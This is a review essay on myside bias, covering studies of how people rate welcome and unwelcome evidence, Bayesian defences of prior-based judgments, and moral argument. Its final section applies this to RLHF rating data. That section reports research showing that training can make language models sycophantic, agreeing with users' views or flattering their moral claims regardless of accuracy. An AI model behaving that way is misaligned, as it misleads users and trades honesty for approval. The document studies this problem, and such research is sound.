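Drummond and Fischhoff (2019), in *Does “putting on your thinking cap” reduce myside bias*, tested reminders with supporters and opponents of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law known as Obamacare. Each participant read one of two versions of a news-style article about a real study. One version reported that the law had improved young adults' access to health care, the other that it had made no difference, and the rest of the text was identical. Participants rated the study on six statements, such as whether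 the evidence was convincing, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Some participants took an 11-question test of scientific reasoning before reading the article, to get them thinking critically, while the control group took it afterwards. In the second experiment, another group took a numeracy test first. In the third, one group took the scientific reasoning test first and was also told to apply those thinking skills when judging the quality of the science and the strength of the evidence. The three experiments had 605, 870 and 824 participants. The table gives the average rating of welcome evidence minus the average rating of unwelcome evidence.

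| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Reasoning test first | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Number test first | – | 0.50 | – |
| Reasoning test first, with instructions | – | – | 0.39 |

Taking a test first did not reliably reduce the bias alone in any experiment. Taking the reasoning test and also receiving the instructions roughly halved it, from 0.83 to 0.39, a statistically significant reduction. Most of this came from ratings of welcome evidence, which fell by 0.28, while ratings of unwelcome evidence rose by 0.16.

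It is hard to say how much the instructions contributed. The gap was only 0.10 smaller with the test and instructions than with the test alone, which could easily be chance, and no group received the instructions without the test. Given the margin of error, the whole reduction could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.8 points. The control group's gap was also unusually large, compared with 0.66 in the second experiment, which recruited from the same website.

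The instructions did not help high scorers on the reasoning test significantly more than low scorers, which goes against the idea that skilled reasoners can avoid the bias when told to. In the third experiment, each additional correct answer went with a gap about 0.10 points wider, so a participant with nine correct answers would have had a gap of roughly 0.86, and one with four a gap of 0.36. The second experiment found a weaker link in the same direction, and the first found none. By contrast, Marin and colleagues found that among Finns told to be objective when rating fallacies, better scientific reasoners showed a smaller gap. The materials may explain the difference, as skilled reasoners can reject an obvious fallacy outright, whereas a real study usually has both strengths and weaknesses for them to emphasise.

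In Drummond and Fischhoff's second and third experiments, participants also chose the best criticism of the study from three options. Those who had taken the reasoning test first did better (81 against 73 per cent in the second experiment). People were as likely to find the flaw in a study they liked as in one they disliked, but they still rated the study they liked more highly. They could see the flaw when a question directed them to it, but gave it less weight when they liked the result. Similarly, Wolfe and Kurby found that agreement changed how readily students accepted arguments without changing how well they told sound ones from unsound ones.

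Macpherson and Stanovich varied the instructions more directly in 2007, telling some participants to set their own opinions aside. This reduced the bias when participants wrote arguments but apparently did little when they evaluated experiments. A person can deliberately balance a list of arguments by thinking of more for the neglected side, but it is less clear what they should do differently to rate an experiment without bias.

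In *Considering the opposite*, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) had supporters and opponents of the death penalty evaluate studies of whether it deters murder. One group was told to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and remained about as biased as a group with no such instruction. Another group got a more specific instruction, to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. In this group, the bias largely disappeared.

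The contrast suggests that people told to be objective wanted to be fair. They may have believed they already were, since the flaws they found in unwelcome studies were often real. Asking about the opposite result makes readers look for the same flaws in a study they like, a search that Edwards and Smith think people usually skip. So the reminder explanation seems partly right, provided that the reminder tells people how to check their judgment as well as asking them to be fair.

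### Reasoning as arguing

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, propose that human reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and judging their attempts to persuade us. Someone trying to win an argument has little use for reasons against their own position, because the other person will supply them. On this theory, myside bias is normal when people produce arguments, and it goes unchecked when they reason alone. More intelligent people would defend their side better without being more inclined to question it, as Perkins found when he asked students to write down arguments.

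Mercier and Sperber expect people to be more discerning when they evaluate other people's arguments, because accepting bad ones would harm them. But they don't expect neutrality, since someone on guard against being misled will examine an unwelcome claim more closely than a welcome one. Groups should therefore reason better than individuals if their members disagree, listen to one another and want the right answer. Members who already agree have nobody to raise objections, and may become more confident or more extreme.

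The best evidence about groups comes from logic puzzles. In *Collaborative reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil asked students which of four cards they must turn over to test a rule. About 9 per cent of students solved the puzzle alone, compared with about 75 per cent of groups of five or six. If groups had succeeded only when at least one member would have solved it alone, about 40 per cent would have done so (1 − 0.91⁵·⁵). Discussion seems to have helped some groups find an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

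These results are easier to establish than the evolutionary story and don't depend on it. But they may not carry over to disagreements about values. Once somebody explains the card puzzle, the others can see that the answer is right, but in an argument about abortion, group members can point out bad reasoning on each side and still be unable to show that one conclusion is correct.

### Moral issues

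Many moral issues combine testable and distal beliefs. Research can test whether the death penalty deters murder, but not whether a murderer deserves to die. Cognitive ability and clear instructions might help people judge an argument about deterrence on its merits. They will probably help less with an argument about what a murderer deserves, where people disagree about what counts as a good reason as well as about the conclusion.

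In Edwards and Smith's first experiment, students had clear instructions to judge only whether an argument's conclusion followed. Their opinions about parental consent for abortion still correlated at .77 with their ratings of the argument for it and at −.72 with their ratings of the argument against it, so opinion accounted for more than half of the variation in ratings. For the death sentence for murderers under 16, the correlations were only .11 and −.07. That is surely a moral issue too, so a moral topic does not guarantee a strong bias, and researchers have to ask people how committed they are on the particular issue.

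Considering the opposite may also be harder to apply to moral arguments. A reader can easily imagine the same study of the death penalty with a different result, but an argument that murderers deserve to die contains no result to reverse. The reader could ask whether they would accept a similar appeal to desert if it led to a conclusion they disliked, but their convictions could also influence which cases they consider similar.

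## When rating one's own side higher is reasonable

Rating evidence for one's own side more highly can be reasonable, although the studies described so far treat it as a fault. An opinion can summarise what a person has already learned, and it would be odd to ignore that when judging a new claim. Someone who hears from a neighbour that a dog is loose in the street will probably believe it. If the neighbour reports a tiger, the same person will start to doubt that the neighbour saw correctly.

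Scientists also judge research reports to be of higher quality when the reports agree with their own beliefs. Koehler (1993) found this in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, where he tested advanced graduate students in the sciences and surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversial issue. Among the students, the effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs. Either scientific training doesn't remove myside bias, or part of what looks like bias is a sensible use of what scientists already know.

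### Why a source loses trust by contradicting us

Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, defend the second possibility. People usually learn the outcome of a medical trial or a crime survey from a report, which can be wrong. If a report conflicts with what a person has good reason to believe, the conflict is some evidence that the source is unreliable.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, shows how much trust the source should lose. It multiplies the initial probability of each possibility by how likely the new evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

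Suppose a reader is 80 per cent sure that the death penalty does not deter murder. She hears about a study by a team she doesn't know and is 70 per cent sure that the team is reliable. A reliable team gets the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and an unreliable one 50 per cent of the time.

If the team reports that the death penalty does not deter murder, it agrees with her. A reliable team would report this with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, because either she is right and so is the team, or both are wrong. An unreliable team would report it with probability 0.5. Her trust in the team becomes

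0.7 × 0.74 / (0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.518 / 0.668 ≈ 0.78

If the team reports that the death penalty does deter murder, a reliable team would have done so with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and her trust becomes

0.7 × 0.26 / (0.7 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.182 / 0.332 ≈ 0.55

So she trusts the team at 78 per cent if it agrees with her and at 55 per cent if it contradicts her, even though its methods are the same in both cases. A reader who is 80 per cent sure of the opposite will show the same gap in the other direction. A researcher comparing the two would see what looks like myside bias in both, although neither has made a mistake.

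The gap grows with the reader's confidence:

| How sure the reader is of the claim | Trust after the source agrees | Trust after the source contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 78% | 55% |
| 95% | 80% | 40% |

Baccini and Hartmann (2022), in *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, list three regularities in the research: people favour their own side, neutral people tend not to show the bias, and people with firmer opinions show more of it. All three appear in the table, so finding that firmer opinions go with larger gaps is not enough to show that emotion or wishful thinking is involved.

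This defence depends on the reader being unsure about the source. If she were certain that the team was reliable, its report could not change her trust in it. The defence therefore suits experiments in which people read about studies, such as those by Lord, Ross and Lepper on the death penalty or Drummond and Fischhoff on health insurance. It has less force when the text gives all the reasons and the writer's honesty hardly matters, as in the paragraphs about abortion. It has least force in the Argument Evaluation Test, where participants are told to accept the figures as correct.

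### Counting an opinion twice

A reader can trust a source less without giving its report less weight. In the example, the reader's confidence in her claim rises from 80 to 93 per cent if the team agrees with her and falls to 53 per cent if it contradicts her. The report counts equally in both directions because it multiplies or divides the odds by about 3.5. A reader with the opposite opinion would give it the same weight.

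Baron has proposed as a general standard that the weight of a piece of evidence should not depend on what a person believed beforehand. Hahn and Harris call this the neutral evidence principle and reject it, because people who disagree about a claim will also disagree about how much to trust the source. In this example, though, their objection applies only to the source's later reports. When the same team reports on a new question about which the reader has no opinion, she should become 81 per cent confident in its answer if it agreed with her the first time and 72 per cent if it contradicted her.

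People can easily discount a report more than this reasoning justifies. Suppose the reader lowers her trust in the team to 55 per cent because it contradicted her, and then uses that lower figure to decide how much the same report should count. Her confidence in her claim would fall only to 61 per cent, when it should fall to 53. The 53 already allows for the chance that the team is unreliable, so she has counted her opinion against the report twice.

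Baccini and Hartmann build a discount of this kind into the weight of an argument. They start from x, the probability of the argument if the claim is false divided by its probability if the claim is true, so that an argument for the claim has an x below 1 and an argument against it has an x above 1. A person whose confidence in the claim is b perceives a different value:

x′ = 2x · (1 − b)^γ / [b^γ + (1 − b)^γ]

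Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how the person's confidence distorts the weight. With b = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, x′ is two thirds of x. An opposing argument with x = 2 should lower the person's confidence from 80 to 67 per cent, but lowers it only to 75.

Baccini and Hartmann argue that rating one's own side higher can be rational under certain conditions. A person who hears an argument also considers whether the claim fits the rest of what they believe, and a good fit is further evidence for it. But the person probably took this fit into account when forming the opinion. Baccini and Hartmann recognise this and reply that the person is now asking whether the claim still fits in the light of the new argument. That is a new question, but its answer will often rest on the same beliefs as before.

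In their model, the order of arguments also matters. Someone who starts at 50 per cent and reads an argument for the claim (x = 0.5) and then one against it (x = 2) ends at about 55 per cent. In the reverse order they end at about 46 per cent, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating gives 50 per cent both times.

### Being right on average

Hahn and Harris judge a way of reasoning by how accurate it makes people over many cases. They cite a simulation by the philosopher Erik Olsson in which Bayesian reasoners learned from the world and from one another, and revised their trust in each other according to what the others said. Most converged on the truth, but some ended up believing something false and distrusting everybody who disagreed with them.

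The earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose the reader is 80 per cent sure of her view on each of four unrelated issues, and one source contradicts her on all of them. Her trust in the source falls from 70 to 55, 39, 25 and then 15 per cent. If the source had agreed with her each time, her trust would have risen to 92 per cent. After the four contradictions, another on a fifth issue lowers her confidence in her view only from 80 to 76 per cent.

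If her opinions were independent, she would almost never be wrong on all four, and the source would usually deserve her distrust. But people often take their views on several issues from the same party, newspaper or family. If that party, newspaper or family is mistaken, the views will be wrong together, and she will come to distrust a source that was right every time. Her method may still serve most people well, but those who start with a bad set of opinions have little chance of discovering their mistakes.

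### Knowledge and wishes

In Quillette's *The Bias that Divides Us* (2020), Stanovich accepts that using a prior opinion to judge new evidence is often rational. He calls this knowledge projection, and says it is rational only if the opinion represents real knowledge and not just a wish for something to be true.

He gives the example of a psychology professor evaluating a new study of how heritable intelligence is. The professor knows the evidence that heritability is substantial but would like it to be zero. It is reasonable for the professor to be wary of a study that reports zero, because that result conflicts with the existing evidence. It would be irrational to be wary of a study that reports substantial heritability just because the result is unwelcome.

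This condition is hard to apply to oneself. *Bias in bias recognition* reports that people see others, but not themselves, as biased by preexisting beliefs and social stigmas. People who project a wish usually believe they are projecting knowledge. Stanovich thinks that intelligent and educated people with strong ideological commitments are especially likely to make this mistake. They tend to assume they reasoned their way to their convictions, when much of what they believe came from temperament and upbringing. An opinion can also rest on real evidence that the person collected from only one side.

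Some people realise that they are departing from the evidence. *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) found that people notice when moral concerns influence their beliefs, and approve of it. *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, by the same psychologists, describes an everyday "ethics of belief" that does not always demand impartiality. Someone may think, for example, that loyalty requires them to believe a friend's account of a quarrel. Philosophers disagree about whether moral considerations can ever be good reasons for a belief, but such considerations are not knowledge in Stanovich's sense.

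### What a rating asks

Whether people's opinions should affect how they rate an argument also depends on what they are asked. They may be asked whether its premises are true, whether the premises support the conclusion, or whether the argument is persuasive.

Someone might argue that the state should not execute murderers because executions do not deter murder. Readers can reasonably use their existing beliefs about deterrence to judge whether the premise is true, as in the Bayesian example. Whether the premise supports the conclusion is a separate question. A reader who wants to keep the death penalty could accept the premise and still say that the conclusion doesn't follow, because they think murderers deserve to die.

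The argument leaves out a premise, that a punishment is right only if it deters, so what looks like opinion interfering with a judgment of support may be disagreement about that premise. Once it is written in, supporters and opponents of the death penalty can agree that the conclusion follows. They still disagree about whether the premise is true, and their opinions can reasonably affect that judgment. Researchers could write in missing premises to separate moral disagreement from poor judgment of reasoning, at least for arguments short enough to complete.

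Persuasiveness is more ambiguous. If readers are asked whether an argument changed their mind, their prior opinion is bound to matter, since someone who is already 95 per cent sure has little room to become surer. If they are asked whether it would persuade other people, they are making a prediction, which their own side should not affect. Among published studies, Jirschitzka and colleagues asked how convincing each argument was, while Edwards and Smith asked how far the conclusion followed from the premise. A gap between supporters' and opponents' ratings is harder to justify when the question is whether the conclusion follows.

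Rating one's own side higher is hardest to excuse when judging syllogisms. According to Stanovich, conservatives find it harder than liberals to recognise a valid syllogism that ends "therefore, marijuana should be legal", and liberals find it harder when the conclusion is that nobody has the right to end the life of a fetus. Validity depends only on the form of the argument, so knowledge about drugs or abortion is irrelevant. Stanovich and Toplak compare judging validity to a scientist running a control group that they fully expect to do worse than the treatment group. The scientist ignores that expectation until the test is over, then uses the result to revise it.

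The one exception is when the premises are known to be true and the conclusion is known to be false, because the reasoning must then contain an error. A mathematician who reads a proof that 1 = 2 is right to conclude that a step is faulty before finding it. Knowing that a conclusion is true does not show that the reasoning is good, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The exception also applies less strongly to opinions on abortion, since none is as secure as the knowledge that 1 does not equal 2.

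### Repugnant conclusions

Stanovich's condition fits factual questions best. If only testable beliefs count as knowledge, people should never let a moral opinion influence how they rate an argument, and many moral philosophers would disagree with that.

One person may reasonably reject a moral premise that another accepts. For example, one argument against abortion holds that killing a human being is always wrong, that a fetus is a human being, and that killing a fetus is therefore wrong. A reader whose considered moral view is that killing is wrong only if the victim is conscious will reject the first premise. She may rate the argument as valid and still think it a bad reason to oppose abortion.

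Doubt about a conclusion can also be a reason to doubt its premises. Suppose someone argues that the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness, and that framing an innocent man would produce the most happiness by preventing a deadly riot. It follows that framing him would be right. A reader who thinks each premise is 90 per cent likely, and independent of the other, should think the conclusion is at least 81 per cent likely (0.9 × 0.9). If she is nearly certain that framing an innocent man is wrong, she cannot consistently hold all three opinions. She may decide that the first premise is less plausible than it seemed.

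John Rawls gave the name reflective equilibrium to the method of adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Someone using it may give up a judgment about a case because of a principle, or a principle because of a firm judgment. On this method, rating an argument lower because of its conclusion is part of moral reasoning.

The objection is that this protects prejudice. Someone certain that interracial marriage was wrong could have rejected every argument for allowing it because they found its conclusion repugnant. Peter Singer has long argued that everyday moral reactions may be remnants of religion, upbringing or evolution, and that philosophers should not test a moral theory by how well it matches them. Defenders reply that reflective equilibrium gives weight only to considered judgments, which people make calmly and without a personal stake,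 and that it also requires people to revise those judgments. But people decide for themselves whether their judgments meet this standard, and the most prejudiced will probably decide that theirs do.

Singer's alternative has a difficulty too, because every moral argument starts from some premise that the reader accepts without proof. It therefore seems reasonable to let a repugnant conclusion lower one's rating of the premises, as long as one can say which premise is wrong and is willing to give it up in other arguments. For example, a reader who rejects the principle of greatest happiness because of the framed man can't later use it to defend a policy she likes.

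The Bayesian defence rests on accuracy, so it doesn't extend to moral questions, which may have no agreed answer to measure accuracy against. Hahn and Harris separate beliefs about facts from attitudes for this reason. They also point out that their defence concerns whether people are rational and doesn't settle whether they are fair. A debate judge who has agreed to be impartial, for example, should not favour her own side, even if she has good reasons for being on it.

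### Telling bias from a reasonable prior

Since rating one's own side higher can be reasonable, researchers need other evidence to show that it is a mistake. Hahn and Harris complain that most experiments show only that responses differ between conditions. They would call a tendency a bias only if it makes people less accurate on average and some other available procedure would do better.

A good test for bias is to show readers studies that have the same flaw but support opposite sides. Readers may reasonably trust a study more when they expected its result, but a sample of 40 people is equally small whatever the study found. Their expectations therefore don't justify calling the sample too small only when they dislike the result. Drummond and Fischhoff's participants spotted a study's flaw equally often whether or not they liked its findings, but rated the study more highly overall when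 they did. A reasonable prior could produce this pattern, so it is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears.

The extra time that Edwards and Smith's students spent on opposing arguments is also ambiguous. A reader with limited time should look for errors where they are most likely, but she then has to allow for having looked harder there. If two arguments each contain four flaws, she might find three in the argument she studies closely and one in the argument she skims, and she would be wrong to conclude that the first is three times as bad.

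Researchers can also measure how confident people are in a claim and how much they trust a source before showing them its report. Bayes' rule then predicts how much both should change. A reader who starts with 80 per cent confidence and 70 per cent trust should drop to about 53 per cent confidence if the report contradicts the claim. If she stays at 80 or becomes more confident, she has given the report too little weight.

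This would show an error without showing that she wanted to be right. In experiments from the 1960s, people saw a sample of coloured chips and estimated which of two bags it had come from. After evidence that should have cancelled out, their estimates did not always return to the starting point, even though they had no reason to prefer either bag. To show that wishes are responsible, researchers need to vary what people want while keeping the evidence the same. For example, they could promise a randomly chosen half of the participants a payment if a claim turns out to be true. If that half finds the same evidence for the claim more convincing than the other half does, knowledge of the subject cannot explain the difference.

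On moral issues, researchers can check whether people treat a premise the same way whichever side it supports. Stanovich describes how Americans divided by party in May 2020 over demonstrations against stay-at-home orders, with one side deploring the risk to public health. A few weeks later, when people demonstrated for other reasons, the two sides swapped positions on large gatherings. Someone could defend the switch with a value judgment that one cause was worth the risk and the other was not. But if they also changed their estimate of how easily the virus spreads in a crowd, their values would not justify that change.

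## How people's own views affect their ratings of AI-written text

AI companies pay people to judge the text that language models produce, and they use these judgments to compare and train models. When the text is about a contested issue, the raters' own opinions can affect their judgments.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and records which is better. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers raters prefer. They then train the language model to produce more of the answers that the reward model scores highly.

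### From a rater's opinion to a model's answers

A common way to turn choices into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a number r and assumes that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The difference in reward between two answers, A and B, is therefore ln[P / (1 − P)], where P is the share of raters who prefer A.

Suppose two equally good answers about the death penalty differ only in that one argues for abolishing it and the other for keeping it. Each rater picks the answer for their own side 70 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of the raters are abolitionists, they and the other raters together pick the abolitionist answer 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 per cent of the time, and its reward is 0.49 higher. Training typically multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developers push for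 reward. A model that started out giving each answer half the time would give the abolitionist one 62 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 88 per cent at β = 4. These figures are invented, but they show how training can turn a moderate lean among raters into a strong one in the model.

If the raters were evenly split on the death penalty, their preferences would cancel out and the model would not favour either side, but it could still learn to agree with whoever is asking. Suppose each rater writes a prompt that reveals their own opinion and then judges the replies. Raters on both sides favour replies that agree with them, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to replies that agree with the user, whatever the user thinks. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy.

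Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. The direction of the change depends on the covariance, in the original model's replies, between endorsing the user's belief and earning reward. If a share p of the replies endorse the belief, this covariance is

p(1 − p) × (average reward of endorsing replies − average reward of the others)

The model therefore starts to agree more with users whenever replies that endorse their views receive higher rewards on average, even if the difference is small. In the computational experiments, such differences were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tested.

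Raters' opinions are what a developer wants to know when raters are in effect voting on what a model should say, but they distort the result when raters are judging how well an answer argues for its conclusion. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that developers should decide what role raters' judgments play and design the process to match. On politically controversial questions, it suggests that developers should seek binding input from the wider community.

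### Approval of answers on political issues

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how people's own positions affect their ratings of AI answers on 20 US political issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They adapted 200 prompts, some neutral and some heated, from Reddit posts and generated eight answers to each. Five were ordinary answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one for each side of the issue and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side.

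Each of the 7,434 participants stated their position on four issues and read one answer per issue without knowing which model wrote it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", on a five-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table gives the average approval for four kinds of answer by GPT-5.4.

| Answer | People on the conservative side of the issue | People on the liberal side |
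|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Both groups rated the answer for their own side 0.27 higher than the answer for the other side, slightly more than one step on the five-point scale. Because the average gap includes both sides, it doesn't depend on the two answers being equally strong. The equal gaps also fit the earlier evidence that liberals and conservatives show similar levels of myside bias.

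People may reasonably disapprove of an answer that promotes a policy they oppose, even if they think it is well argued, but other questions gave similar results. Ratings of approval, bias, fairness, and whether the answer included the participant's view all correlated strongly. Participants also rated a one-sided answer for their own side about as fair as the balanced answer, with a difference of at most 2 per cent. Asking raters whether an answer is fair may therefore do little to make them notice that it leaves out the other side.

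Strong dislike was uncommon. About 8 per cent of answers got an average score of 0.25 or lower, with 14 per cent of one-sided answers and 4 per cent of balanced ones scoring that low. People who disliked an answer complained that it was one-sided, oversimplified the problem, repeated generic talking points or ignored their concerns. Some found it dehumanising to apply cost-benefit analysis to a moral problem. This last complaint is not necessarily myside bias, since a rater can object to such reasoning even when it supports their own side.

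A different complaint about balanced answers was that they treated an unreasonable view as respectable. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin." On average, approval was less than 10 per cent lower for balanced answers than for answers supporting the participant's own side, but it was 26 per cent lower among conservatives on abortion and 14 per cent lower among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people's disapproval of including the other side at all.

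Because approval depends so much on raters' own positions, the mix of raters can determine which answer wins. Based on the averages in the table, a panel would prefer the one-sided liberal answer to the balanced one if more than about 78 per cent of its raters were on the liberal side, and the one-sided conservative answer if the same share were conservative. GPT's ordinary answer would overtake the balanced one once about 73 per cent of raters were on the liberal side. These figures assume that the panel's members resemble the study's participants and that the answer with the highest average approval wins.

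Party membership would be a poor substitute for asking raters their views on each issue. Many participants gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers, and positions on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to the main left–right division.

### What people believe about the model's politics

A rater may also mark an answer down because they distrust the model that wrote it. Participants in the approval study didn't know which model they were reading, but people are often already suspicious of AI in general. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) cites a Stanford study in which more than 10,000 people from both US parties perceived all 24 models they were shown as leaning liberal. It also warns that some people use such ratings to send a partisan message rather than report what they think.

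DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested the effect of distrust in an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to persuade them of the economists' view while remaining truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that sources favouring the opposing party dominated ChatGPT's training data. A stronger version of this warning added a picture of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

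Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning it fell by 0.86, so the conversation was 28 per cent less persuasive (margin of error 16 to 40 per cent). The share of people who completely abandoned the belief was 34 per cent without a warning and 22 per cent after the stronger one. People who had read either warning were also more resistant to persuasion than a group who read that AI has biases in no particular direction. The claim that AI was biased against their own party therefore seems to have mattered more than the mention of bias itself.

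People who got the stronger warning also rated ChatGPT as less persuasive by 0.31 standard deviations, so about 62 per cent of the unwarned group gave a higher rating than the average warned person. The warned group wrote more during the conversation and argued back more. This resembles Edwards and Smith's finding that people search for objections to arguments they disagree with, although here the participants were reacting to the source's alleged loyalties.

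It may have been reasonable to trust ChatGPT less after the warning, for the Bayesian reasons given earlier. But the participants were in live conversations, where people who argue back get different replies, so the warned participants were not rating exactly the same text as the others. The cleanest test would show raters identical answers with and without a warning.

### Judging AI debates about COVID-19

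Political approval has no right answer, so it can't show whether people's views make their judgments less accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, such as a comparison of cloth and surgical masks. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half held sceptical ones. They decided whether a claim was true, discussed it with AI and then decided again.

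In some sessions, a single AI consultant argued either that the claim was true or that it was false, and was right half the time. In others, two AI debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them. Each format had 448 sessions, with GPT-4o in every role.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% correct | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
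| Consultant, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Consultant, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

A judge's general beliefs had little effect on accuracy. Sceptics were 2 to 4 percentage points less accurate at the start, and debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. Rahman and colleagues report that debate had a much larger advantage over consultancy for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, which could be due to chance). But most of that difference arose because mainstream judges did worse after listening to the consultant. The study's 68 people were too few to rule out moderate differences between the groups.

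A judge's initial answer to the claim mattered more than their general outlook. From the accuracy figures for the consultancy sessions, one can work out how often a judge finished in agreement with the consultant:

| | Consultant was right | Consultant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for the judge's initial answer | 90% | 81% |
| Argued against it | 75% | 51% |

Judges ended up agreeing more often with a wrong consultant who supported their initial answer (81 per cent) than with a right one who opposed it (75 per cent). On average, a consultant's success rate was about 23 percentage points higher when the consultant supported the judge's initial answer, and about 16 points higher when the consultant was right. The judges therefore resembled Rater B, whose grades depended more on agreement than on quality. It was reasonable for judges to give their first answer some weight, because it was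 right about 60 per cent of the time.

The table also shows that a consultant arguing for a wrong answer talked judges out of a correct one about half the time. Myside bias can protect a rater from bad arguments for the other side, so a rater who accepted whatever the AI wrote would score well on impartiality and badly on accuracy.

Debate reduced this problem. Among mainstream judges, a correct answer became wrong in 8.6 per cent of sessions with debate and 22.9 per cent with a consultant. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better with debate. On the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes and on which lower is better, debate scored 0.231 and consultancy 0.335. Always answering "50 per cent" would score 0.25, so judges who heard only one side scored worse than if they had given that answer every time.

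### Agreement with the person asking

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined whether the human preference data used to train language models (RLHF data) reward agreement with the user. The researchers took comparisons from a public dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic, described how the two replies in each pair differed, and used a regression to predict which one raters had preferred. Other things being equal, raters were somewhat more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs. They also favoured truthful replies.

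Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, repeated the analysis on three datasets and separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. An AI grader identified users' claims, judged whether each was valid, and scored each reply on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It matched human experts' judgments of whether a reply agreed inappropriately about 92 per cent of the time. The researchers then calculated how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus how often it was less agreeable.

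| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, raters had a weak preference for agreement. The two replies were often equally agreeable, and when they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF (the Anthropic data) and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims, which is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that raters generally reward flattery.

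The figures for moral claims are more worrying, at least for Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two models' replies to their own prompts. Someone who describes a quarrel and then votes for the reply that takes their side is judging their own case. The preference for agreement was smaller in the other two datasets, perhaps because HH-RLHF used paid workers who imagined being the user and Community Alignment recruited people from five countries to capture diverse values. Raters also favoured agreement more when the user's message showed little openness to disagreement, as one would expect if convictions drive the bias.

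These figures measure agreement with the claim in the prompt, not with an opinion the rater stated separately, so they are indirect evidence of myside bias. The moral rows also depend on which moral claims an AI grader labeled invalid, and those labels are harder to check than labels of factual errors.

Experiments with live chatbots avoid some of these problems because the user and the rater are certainly the same person. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed content moderation, the four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be more sycophantic and one to be less sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions.

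In separate tests, the accuracy-first version gave correct answers under pressure from a user 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the ordinary version and 9 per cent for the most sycophantic. But participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary version. The sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated opinions 72 per cent of the time on one benchmark. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed modest differences.

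People don't seem to recognise agreement as a bias. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a 2025 preprint by Steve Rathje and colleagues, participants saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed as highly biased. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) looked at advice about personal conflicts. In written comments, 7 per cent of people who had used a sycophantic model called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8 per cent of those who had used a less sycophantic one, a difference that could be due to chance.

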